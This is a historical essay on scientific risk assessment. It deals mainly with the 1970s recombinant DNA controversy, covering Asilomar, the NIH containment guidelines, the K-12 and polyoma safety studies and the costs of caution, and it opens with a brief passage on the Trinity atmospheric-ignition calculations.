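The best defence of the decision to go ahead is that it rested on more than one calculation. Hot air loses energy faster than nitrogen fusion can supply it, and an early atomic bomb also could not heat enough air to start the reaction. If the air trapped radiation, that radiation would absorb the heat. Hawkins added in the project's official history that matter throughout the visible universe is generally stable, which would be surprising if it were easy to ignite.

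Ord and colleagues agree that separate arguments help greatly. If two entirely independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in 10,000. The ignition arguments were not entirely independent, because they shared some nuclear theory and most came from a handful of people who worked closely together. But the claim that Trinity had too little energy to ignite the atmosphere needed so little theory, and had so much room for error, that it is hard to think of a mistake that would have overturned it along with the rest.

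The deliberate exaggeration in LA-602 protects well against errors in the quantities it includes, but less well against anything it leaves out. Wiescher and Langanke point to a missing reaction, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. This reaction is far less dangerous than the nitrogen reaction Teller had in mind. It releases very little energy and could not have helped to ignite anything, so it was reasonable to ignore it. Yet by the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, and some of the carbon-14 they produced is still in everyone's body.

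Ord also criticises the conditions in which the physicists checked their work. Secrecy meant that no outsider reviewed it, and people who badly wanted a bomb before Germany had one were poorly placed to look for reasons to stop. He suggests that the project could have asked one group to make the strongest case against the test and another to analyse the problem from scratch. The project did some of this informally, since Bethe and Konopinski worked on the problem separately and Teller, who had raised the fear, helped to test it. But Teller was also the project's keenest advocate of a much larger bomb, so he was hardly a neutral judge of its safety.

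A second group would have needed few people in a project that employed well over 100,000. The experiments would have been harder, because measuring nitrogen fusion properly took a purpose-built accelerator. Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed in the summer of 1942 that such evidence was necessary, but the Oak Ridge team did not obtain it until the 1950s, after the United States had exploded atomic bombs in the air and under the sea.

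## The recombinant DNA alarm, 1971 to 1976

The physicists who feared igniting the atmosphere in 1942 could estimate the danger from laws they already knew. The biologists who grew uneasy about recombinant DNA thirty years later had no theory that could predict whether a new organism would cause disease, so they could find out only by doing the experiments they feared.

### Cutting and joining DNA

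A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for one protein. Almost all living things use the same chemical code, so a gene from one species can sometimes work in another. To transfer a gene, biologists cut DNA with a restriction enzyme, which bacteria make to chop up the DNA of viruses that infect them. Some of these enzymes leave short "sticky" ends, which attach to any DNA that the same enzyme has cut, whatever organism it came from. A second enzyme seals the join.

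Biologists then need many copies of the new DNA, which they can make by gene cloning. They splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many bacteria contain and that multiplies separately from the main chromosome. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, and every descendant of that bacterium can carry the gene. One bacterium can become 100 billion in a day, according to a 1977 documentary replayed in Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025).

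The bacterium was nearly always *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which biologists understood better than any other organism. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Laboratories mostly used K-12, a strain that came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. One of the main questions in the dispute became whether K-12 could still live in people after fifty years in laboratories.

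### Berg's cancelled experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know how genes work in animal cells. He planned to use SV40, a small monkey virus, to carry bacterial genes into those cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined his laboratory in 1970, set out to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them for study.

SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and it could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. It had also infected the monkey kidney cells in which manufacturers grew the first polio vaccines, so several million people had received vaccine containing the virus before anyone noticed.

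In June 1971 Mertz described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, the 31-year-old virologist who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying the tumour virus's genes might escape, settle in people's guts and spread cancer through the population. In 1973 he told *Science* magazine that research on such viruses was in a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

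Berg later said he was surprised by the call and then outraged. But he asked friends and colleagues about the experiment, and several doubted it was wise. That autumn he decided not to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. Berg said in an interview for the 1977 documentary that there had been no hard data, but that he could not convince himself the experiment was "totally without any risk". He would have taken the risk if he had been the only one exposed, but he doubted he had the right to take it for the people around him. This is a reasonable ground for stopping, but we can infer little from it about how likely he thought the harm was.

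Mertz's recollections differ. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) quotes a 1977 interview in which Mertz remembered being uneasy about genetic engineering and wanting nothing more to do with the project. Decades later Mertz told Distillations that the project had been a really good one and that the halt had been "a little distressing". Both accounts may be true, but the difference between them is a reason not to rely on what any of the participants said later about their state of mind.

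In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any virus they worked with caused cancer in people, and cancer rates had not visibly changed among those who had received the contaminated vaccine. That weakened Pollack's case somewhat but did not settle the matter, because cancers can take decades to appear and nobody had ever carried SV40 genes in their gut bacteria. Berg told the meeting that working without precautions meant playing "Russian roulette" with other people's health as well as their own.

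Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for progress against cancer. James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, objected that the people who died might have no connection with the research. Berg also had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed. None was ill, but the result showed how easily a virus could get from a test tube into the people handling it.

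### The letters of 1973 and 1974

The technique soon advanced despite the abandoned experiment. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, found that a restriction enzyme called EcoRI left sticky ends when it cut DNA, which made the pieces easy to join. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to combine two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. They put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, where it multiplied.

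Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how two younger researchers asked the organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the possible hazards. The discussion took about half an hour on the last morning. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, to set up a committee.

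The Singer–Söll letter appeared in *Science* in September 1973. It warned that scientists might create hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", some of which could endanger laboratory workers and the public. It also mentioned possible medical benefits. The Academy asked Berg to take charge.

By then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. Researchers elsewhere were asking for Cohen's plasmid, the only suitable one available. Berg said at Asilomar in 1975 that some callers had described "some kind of a horror experiment" and, when asked about the danger, had not thought about it.

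Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and the public letter they drafted came out in July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

1. Making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, or that combined resistances in ways not found in nature.
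2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

Bacteria that resisted antibiotics or produced toxins might make infections harder to treat, and bacteria carrying virus genes might increase cancer or other diseases. The letter also advised scientists to think carefully before cloning any animal DNA, since many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. It described the concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and acknowledged that some worthwhile experiments might never be done.

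Eleven people signed, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, but their signatures are imperfect evidence of how worried each of them was. No plasmid specialist had been at the MIT meeting. According to one account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen feared the letter would single out his field and threatened to write his own, and Berg then invited him to sign.

The letter started a moratorium, though it never used the word, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. The historian Matthew Cobb told Distillations that the term came into the discussion from debates about nuclear weapons. Leo Szilard had failed to get this kind of cooperation in 1939, when one French team's refusal wrecked his plan to keep fission research secret. Berg's group had several advantages. The field was small, most of its leaders knew one another, and they knew of no country trying to make weapons with the technique.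 The group also asked for much less than Szilard had. Scientists could go on publishing and doing most other experiments, and an international meeting early in 1975 would decide what came next.

### Who met at Asilomar, and what they left out

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, again at Asilomar. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, counted 86 American scientists and 53 from abroad. A few lawyers also attended, along with 16 journalists who had promised to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

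Berg had drawn up the guest list, and nearly everyone on it was a molecular biologist. They were insiders in recombinant DNA research, but the danger they had met to discuss was an epidemic, and few of them knew much about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who knew the subject, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, later noted the lack of ecologists.

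Some of the people who had worried earliest did not attend the meeting. Pollack turned down his place and suggested Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, whose team had isolated a gene in 1969 and then held a press conference to warn about how others might use such work. Beckwith declined because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the research should stop altogether. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists to which he belonged, instead sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

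The organisers kept biological weapons, medical uses such as altering human genes, and commercial applications off the agenda. Decades later, Berg said they had done this deliberately, because time was short and it was premature to discuss applications that were "so speculative and certainly not imminent" when the urgent question was public health.

The shortage of time was real, but the other reason is weaker. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Berg knew about it before the meeting. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with the technique. The Soviet government had also secretly begun a programme to use the new genetics in weapons. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), one working group's report did warn of military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

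### The arguments

Much depended on whether *E. coli* K-12 could become dangerous. Anderson and another British bacteriologist, Williams Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, was more worried. He had responded to the Berg letter by sending hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he argued for tighter restrictions and described conditions in which *E. coli* might be hazardous. The panel on plasmids had tried to estimate some of the relevant probabilities, and its estimates were among the closest things anyone had to data on the hazard, but Fredrickson thinks the meeting moved too fast for people to take in the panel's long report.

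The panel on animal viruses thought most experiments could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, refused to sign its report. Lewis studied natural hybrids of SV40 and a virus that infects human airways, and in 1971 he had been reluctant to send samples to Watson's laboratory unless the recipients agreed to precautions. He now wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the panel unanimously endorsed a version of the report closer to his view.

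The panel on "shotgun" experiments with animal DNA put all of them in its highest class of hazard. In these experiments, researchers clone random fragments of an animal's entire DNA, so they do not know in advance which genes they are copying. The panel was especially worried about mammals, because their DNA was more likely to contain something that could infect people. The classification dismayed many researchers, since few laboratories had the facilities it would require.

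Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, proposed that scientists breed bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, rather than rely only on walls and air filters. The idea was popular, partly because it turned a question about risk into a technical problem that geneticists knew how to work on. But nobody had yet made such a strain, and Cohen compared the plan to waiting for the Messiah.

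Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted the moratorium to end without the detailed restrictions that the plasmid panel had proposed. Singer asked him what had changed, but no answer survives on the conference tapes. The reporter Victor McElheny later summed up Watson's position as a refusal to let rules stop his work when nobody could quantify the risk. Watson had a point that proportionate rules are hard to write without some estimate, though a risk that nobody can measure is not necessarily small. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist and Nobel laureate, worried more about what politicians would do, and warned against recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

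### The lawyers and the vote

The scientists still had not agreed by the third evening. Singer had arranged for her husband Daniel, a lawyer, to bring a panel of legal experts, who spoke after dinner. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that deciding how much risk was acceptable was an ethical judgement, which they were not competent to make alone. He said that freedom of thought did not include freedom to injure people. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained that an accident could bring a multi-million-dollar lawsuit against both a scientist and a university. He added that juries, which were "experts in nothing", would help to decide such a case.

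The tapes preserve these remarks, but accounts of the audience's reaction come mostly from memory. Michael Rogers, who covered the meeting for *Rolling Stone*, recalled the room going very quiet. Capron told Distillations that the Singers had privately asked the lawyers to shake people up. Fredrickson concludes that the talk made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started.

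The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and the participants had until noon to accept it. They overwhelmingly backed Brenner's proposal that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. When Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, only four or five people opposed it, among them Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the final wording, a narrower objection than opposing all regulation. Anderson, one of the meeting's harshest critics, voted in favour. He explained in 1990 that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

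The vote is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the participants thought the work was, because they supported the same statement for different reasons. Some wanted protection from an epidemic, and others from Congress, lawsuits or a longer moratorium.

### What they believed at the time

The best contemporary record of their beliefs is the final report, which the Academy approved in May 1975. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that "few, if any" of the participants thought the methods free from any risk. They said that ignorance had compelled them to be cautious, and recognised that many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". During the meeting, Brenner had asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with absolutely no hazard, and paused for effect,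 which suggests he did not expect anyone to say yes.

Neither the Berg letter nor the final report gave a probability. Grace points out that the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think the research was probably dangerous. Berg's explanation in 1977, that he could not rule out all risk, would fit a private estimate of either one in ten or one in a million, so there is no way to check how well calibrated he was.

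Later recollections tend to make the fear sound smaller. Boyer said that they had all "perhaps overreacted somewhat", and Cohen that they had raised concerns "coming out of thin air". Both men had signed the 1974 letter, and both were speaking after years in which nothing had gone wrong. Berg was more guarded in March 1977, while the controversy continued, when the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him whether he regretted speaking out. Distillations quotes him as saying that it had been right "in that time and place", but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

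### Matching containment to risk

The Asilomar report's main rule was that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions would be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more. The report sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. It also said that scientists should not yet do some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs or cloning genes for toxins.

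The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. Its full guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical containment and, if it used *E. coli*, a level of biological containment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the levels as follows.

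| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | The ordinary K-12 strain, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
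| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests in animals |

At the bottom of the scale, cloning DNA from a harmless bacterium that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* required only P1 and EK1. At the top, a shotgun experiment with human or monkey DNA generally needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, so a researcher could make up for a less secure laboratory by using a better-tested strain.

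The weakened strains were a big improvement, but physical containment was still necessary. A dense culture of *E. coli* contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre, or a trillion per litre. If a whole litre escaped and one in 100 million bacteria survived, about 10,000 would still be alive outside the laboratory.

The levels also looked more exact than the knowledge behind them. Nobody had measured the danger of cloning monkey DNA, and the Asilomar report said that estimates would at first be "difficult and intuitive". But the NIH's guidelines were much easier to revise than a law would have been, and within three years the agency began to relax them substantially.

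### Critics who wanted more caution

Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA had helped Watson and Crick work out its structure, thought the guidelines overlooked the main problem. In a letter to *Science* in June 1976, he argued that people can stop splitting atoms or visiting the Moon, but "you cannot recall a new form of life." He thought it especially foolish to use a bacterium that lives in people, and he objected to scientists setting the rules for their own work. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology who had been at Asilomar, worried about moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms, which he thought rarely happened in nature. He wanted to confine the research to a few high-security laboratories.

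Chargaff was right that an escaped organism, unlike a faulty machine, can multiply, which makes a mistake more serious but no more likely. Sinsheimer's argument depended on how often genes move between distant species, and biologists later found that this happens more often than he supposed. Replacing *E. coli* would have been a sensible precaution if another bacterium had been ready, but biologists knew much less about the alternatives.

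### The Cambridge hearings

The argument reached the public in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in an ageing biology building, and some of its own biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, had quarrelled with Harvard for years and gladly took up the objectors' cause. The city council held crowded hearings in June and July 1976, where eminent scientists spoke on both sides.

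Vellucci wanted to know whether the scientists could guarantee that there was no risk. They could not, and the Asilomar report had already said so. Scientists had told the public that the danger was serious enough to stop work, without saying how likely it was. They had then said that work could safely resume under rules they had written themselves. It was reasonable for people living nearby to ask for a second opinion.

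In July the council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, including a structural engineer and a nun who worked at a hospital. The board heard months of testimony from both sides and, in January 1977, unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards.

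The council put the recommendations into law the next month. The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on those it funded, whereas the Cambridge law also applied to private companies. Scheffler (2025) argues that such local debates, which covered broader questions than Asilomar had, helped the biotechnology industry establish itself around Boston.

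## Testing the recombinant DNA hazard, 1976 to 2025

To start an epidemic, laboratory bacteria carrying foreign DNA would first have to escape and get into someone. They would then have to survive in the gut or pass their new genes to other bacteria that could. The genes would have to make that person ill, and the illness would have to spread. Witnesses at the Cambridge hearings of 1976 mostly argued about all these steps at once, but biologists could test some of them separately.

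If each of four steps had a 1% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four would be one in 100 million. That calculation is misleading, however, if one piece of DNA can make several steps more likely at once, as a plasmid would if it both helped bacteria survive in the gut and made a toxin.

### Whether K-12 could live in the gut

In 1975 Ephraim Anderson and Williams Smith, the British bacteriologists who had spoken at Asilomar, published studies in which volunteers swallowed *E. coli* K-12. The bacteria generally disappeared from the volunteers' stools within days. Over fifty years in laboratories, K-12 had lost the outer coat of sugars that helps wild strains survive in the body, and it had to compete with bacteria much better adapted to living there.

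The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* made the general argument in February 1977 that a laboratory accident was unlikely to establish new bacteria in the human gut, because this is hard to do even on purpose. Conditions in the gut largely determine which bacteria live there. When a baby moves from breast milk to solid food, *E. coli* and other species replace the bacteria that make lactic acid. Early in the twentieth century, the biologist Élie Mechnikov hoped to lengthen people's lives by reversing this change, and fed them lactic acid bacteria in yogurt, but the experiments failed.

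Adding DNA could help K-12 a little, though. Williams, Falkow and colleagues (1976), in *Increased survival in calves of Escherichia coli K-12 carrying an Ent plasmid*, fed calves K-12 with and without a plasmid that carries genes for a diarrhoea toxin, and counted the live bacteria in their dung. The bacteria with the plasmid survived better. They chose this natural plasmid because it was known to cause disease, so the result is weak evidence of what a random piece of frog DNA would do. But it showed that one piece of DNA could affect two steps in the chain.

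Meanwhile Roy Curtiss, who had circulated the worried 16-page memorandum in 1974, made the kind of weakened strain Sydney Brenner had called for at Asilomar. The strain, χ1776, needed an ingredient scarce in the gut to build its cell wall, and bile killed it. One team tried several times and failed to establish it in rats and mice raised without any bacteria, which should have been the easiest animals to colonise. The team could not grow the strain from the animals' droppings or tissues in the two months after a dose. In April 1977 Curtiss told the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that putting foreign DNA into K-12 endangered nobody, except perhaps an extremely careless laboratory worker.

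Some results were less comforting. Stuart Levy of Tufts University found that weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than expected, and Curtiss himself pointed this out to the NIH. Other studies found that *E. coli* lasted longer than predicted in sewage plants, in the air and on laboratory benches. Antibiotics also kill many of the bacteria that normally keep K-12 out of the intestine. *Relative colonizing abilities of human fecal and K 12 strains* (Myhal, Laux and colleagues, 1982) compared how well K-12 and strains from healthy people could colonise the intestines of mice given the antibiotic streptomycin in their drinking water. K-12 can live for weeks in mice treated this way, so a laboratory worker taking antibiotics was probably easier to colonise than the healthy volunteers.

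It was also unclear how often K-12 would pass its plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. Most bacteria there live without oxygen, and Levy's studies had not checked whether these bacteria picked up any genes. Critics suggested testing wild *E. coli* instead of weakened strains, because if even wild bacteria did not pass on the plasmids, it would be safe to assume that weakened ones would not either. Nobody had run this test by the end of 1979.

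K-12 could survive for longer than some people had hoped, but there was no sign that it could establish itself in a healthy person. Later evidence is consistent with this. *Environmental assessment of recombinant DNA fermentations* summarises a 1992 symposium at which five companies reported that recombinant K-12 had died out in every simulated environment they tried and had not passed on its genes. The companies were using the strain or planned to, so they had an interest in the result. European regulators have accepted the same view of its safety, and their 2024 opinion, *Safety evaluation of the food enzyme cellobiose phosphorylase*, still relies on the finding that K-12 is ineffective at colonising the human gut.

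### The Falmouth meeting

In June 1977 about 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on K-12. Many of them studied gut bacteria or epidemics, and Anderson had found such expertise lacking at Asilomar. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts, wrote to the NIH that they had all agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

They reasoned that to cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive stomach acid, stick to the gut wall, resist the body's defences, do damage and then reach another person. Different genes control these abilities, and K-12 lacks several of them. Experimenters had deliberately given it plasmids that help other *E. coli* cause diarrhoea, and even these had not turned it into an effective pathogen. A random fragment of animal DNA was much less likely to do so.

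This was good evidence against the worst fear of 1974, but some participants complained that people were reading too much into Gorbach's letter. They had agreed that K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but not that it could never harm a laboratory worker or that its plasmids would never reach a hardier strain. The letter circulated months before the scientific papers behind it came out, while Congress was considering bills to regulate the research. Opponents of legislation had an incentive to quote it without the qualifications, though the timing does not make its conclusion wrong.

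Virologists held a similar meeting in Ascot, England, in January 1978, supported by the European Molecular Biology Organization. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the organization as a key adviser on guidelines in both Europe and America. The virologists concluded that viral DNA inside K-12 was probably no more dangerous than the virus itself, and usually less. But they were still relying mainly on what they knew about viruses and bacteria, because nobody had yet tested the danger directly by experiment.

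### Putting a tumour virus into bacteria

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, set out to test something close to Robert Pollack's original fear, that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes might infect people. They used polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40 that causes tumours in newborn rodents. Polyoma does not infect people, but mice catch it very easily, and a blood test can detect the antibodies they make even after a tiny dose, so a failure to infect mice would be informative. The guidelines required the strictest containment for the work, which was meant to find out whether such containment was needed.

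Polyoma's DNA is a closed circle of about 5,300 chemical letters. The team cut it open and spliced either one copy, or two copies joined end to end, into a plasmid or into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew these carriers in weakened *E. coli*. They then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, injected other mice with lambda particles or purified DNA, and later checked the animals' blood for antibodies.

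The results appeared in two papers in *Science* in March 1979. The recombinants with one copy of the polyoma DNA infected no mice. That DNA became infectious again once an enzyme cut it free of the plasmid, which showed that it was still intact. Recombinants with two copies could cause infection but were at least ten million times less infectious than the virus.

The difference between one copy and two makes sense because the virus can multiply only if its DNA forms a complete circle again. A single copy would have to come out of the carrier at exactly the right points and join its own ends. When two identical copies are side by side, cells can swap DNA between them, which sometimes releases a complete circle.

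Laboratories had been handling live polyoma for years under much milder rules than P4, so by this measure the guidelines imposed stricter rules on the less dangerous material. The NIH took the results as strong support for loosening the guidelines.

Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned in *Nature* that December whether the experiments had covered all the risks, and critics of the NIH cited their article as showing that the results pointed towards danger. Recombinants with two copies had infected mice. Supporters of the research compared this with the virus itself and saw a tiny risk, while critics compared it with ordinary bacteria, which carry no risk of polyoma. The supporters' comparison is better for deciding how carefully a virologist should work, but the critics were right that the experiment had confirmed a mechanism some people had thought impossible.

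A blood test for infection also could not rule out a risk of cancer, because a piece of virus too damaged to multiply may still contain a gene that makes cells grow out of control. In later experiments, researchers injected newborn rodents with up to two micrograms of recombinant DNA containing polyoma genes, and tumours grew at the injection site. In newborn hamsters, a single polyoma gene was enough to cause tumours, though they took five to ten times as long to appear. This is weak evidence of danger in a laboratory, where people are not normally injected with purified DNA, but it shows that DNA that cannot cause an infection can still cause tumours.

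The polyoma tests also involved only one virus in one kind of bacterium, so their results did not necessarily apply to everything that biologists might want to clone. Together with the gut studies, they indicated that K-12 was very unlikely to spread a tumour virus through the population. Neither set of studies covered what might happen if someone altered an organism that could already cause disease.

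### The rules loosen

The NIH's advisory committee had set the original containment levels by vote in December 1975, after three drafts. The levels were therefore negotiated guesses, but the NIH was slow to revise them as evidence came in. Fredrickson, its director at the time, writes that the agency did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, about 18 months after Falmouth.

The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, and the NIH revised them roughly every three months after that. Fourteen new members joined the advisory committee, including six who were not biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. The committee had voted for this change the previous September and even dropped the requirement to register these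 experiments with a local safety committee.

A minority of the committee's scientists thought this was too fast. They argued that the gut studies were unfinished and that each exemption created pressure for the next. They also worried that the committee was not hearing everything it needed to. In December 1979 it spent much of a morning on a plan to clone pieces of the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. Experts told the members that the last American outbreak had been in 1929. After the vote, Sheldon Krimsky, a member who was not a biologist, told them that the disease had broken out in 1978, right beside the one American laboratory that worked with the virus. That outbreak involved a natural virus, so it was not evidence against recombinant DNA, but it was a good reason to have committee members who did not depend on the experts for their facts.

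By the early 1980s most experiments could go ahead at the lowest level of containment, but some restrictions remained. The NIH still requires special review before anyone gives a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on against it, or clones genes for the most potent toxins. The Berg letter had asked scientists to put off similar experiments in 1974.

### What the caution cost

The moratorium lasted seven months, but the rules that followed mattered more. Containment levels were at their strictest until the end of 1978, so scientists worked under some form of restriction for about four and a half years.

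In an angry letter to Senator Harrison Schmitt, Berg (1979) wrote that experiments often required months of review before they could start, and more if the plan changed. Some leading scientists had gone abroad to do their work. In September 1978, a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to clone the human insulin gene in its high-security laboratory. The attempt failed because their samples were contaminated with rat DNA.

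Companies lost time too. Fornell (1977), in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, passes on a complaint that the guidelines made it impossible to do some of the most promising experiments on *Streptomyces*, the soil bacteria that produce most antibiotics, because they required P4 laboratories that did not exist and a certified safe strain that nobody had made.

Nobody seems to have measured the total delay. If the rules slowed the restricted work by a quarter to a half over those 54 months, they delayed it by 13 to 27 months. Most cloning of harmless bacterial DNA was probably delayed much less. Some researchers also found ways around the rules. The Genentech team that first made human insulin in bacteria, in 1978, built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and the NIH treated synthetic DNA more leniently. The insulin went on sale in the early 1980s,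 so the guidelines cannot have delayed it for long.

A delay in the benefits of recombinant DNA matters to anyone who is ill in the meantime, although Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* argued that it hardly mattered, because the benefits would be worth just as much in 25 years as in 20. Until 1985, doctors treated children who lacked growth hormone with hormone taken from cadavers. Some French batches from 1983 to 1985 carried the agent of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and more than 100 patients died. American regulators approved growth hormone made by recombinant bacteria in October 1985. There is no proof that the guidelines delayed it, but even a year's delay could have done great harm.

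Local rules may have benefited Boston's biotechnology companies, as Scheffler argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), but that would not have helped a researcher waiting for permission in 1977.

### Whether the people who saw no risk were right

Berg quickly changed his mind. By 1977 he was convinced that the earlier fears had been exaggerated, and he was trying to head off legislation. He sent Daniel Nathans, who had also signed the 1974 letter, four drafts of a new letter and said he preferred the shortest, which was perhaps "more positive" (Berg, 1977). In the letter to Schmitt he wrote that the dangers had never been "more than conjectural" and that society now had more to fear from government interference than from the research.

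Researchers had by then carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen no harm. If something never happens in a series of independent trials, its highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. For 250 trials that is 1.2%, which would be an alarming risk of starting an epidemic. The safety record alone could not have justified Berg's confidence in 1977, but the studies of K-12 gave much better grounds for it.

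The safety record became more persuasive as experiments accumulated. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had done "literally millions" of experiments in 20 years without any documented hazard to public health. Even one million trials without harm would put the plausible rate below about three in a million. They also wrote that genes move between species in nature, which removed another early worry. Some scientists had insisted in 1975 that recombinant organisms posed no risk at all, and Berg and Singer reported that the overwhelming view was now that they had been right.

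This admission carries some weight, since the two of them had helped to organise Asilomar. The prevention paradox also largely doesn't apply, because most of the millions of experiments since 1975 took place after the NIH had relaxed the rules, in ordinary laboratories and even in high schools. The lack of harm is therefore unlikely to be due to airlocks. If E. coli K-12 carrying foreign DNA had been as dangerous as people feared, the relaxation should have produced some casualties. The record rules out an epidemic but not a small increase in a common cancer, which could have gone unnoticed.

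James Watson went further than Berg and came to see signing the letter as a mistake. He recalled in a Web of Stories interview that the signatories had "wanted to seem like good guys". During the dispute he called critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents", according to Time's *Doomsday*. If concern for reputation was one of the motives for the 1974 letter, the letter is weaker evidence of danger than it seemed at the time. But Watson is not an ideal witness, because he had spent years arguing against the restrictions that the letter led to.

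Fredrickson thinks that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore the later safety record and benefits, since nobody there could have known about either. By that standard, Berg gave Schmitt a good defence. He said the signatories had not been convinced that disaster was near, but wanted someone to examine the danger before the work went ahead at full speed. SV40 caused tumours in animals, *E. coli* lived in people, and no one had ever combined the two. A seven-month pause in a few kinds of experiment was a way to find out more with fairly little disruption.

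But the signatories could have known more than they did. Specialists in gut bacteria already had good reasons to doubt that K-12 could cause an epidemic, and none of them helped write the 1974 letter. Ray Thornton, a former congressman who chaired the NIH committee from 1980 to 1982, suggested in the National Academies' *Safety Regulations* that the first restrictions may have been too severe because the molecular biologists had lacked help from epidemiologists and immunologists. The 1974 pause was reasonable, but keeping nearly the full restrictions for 18 months after those specialists had met at Falmouth is harder to defend.

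### What the experiments left out

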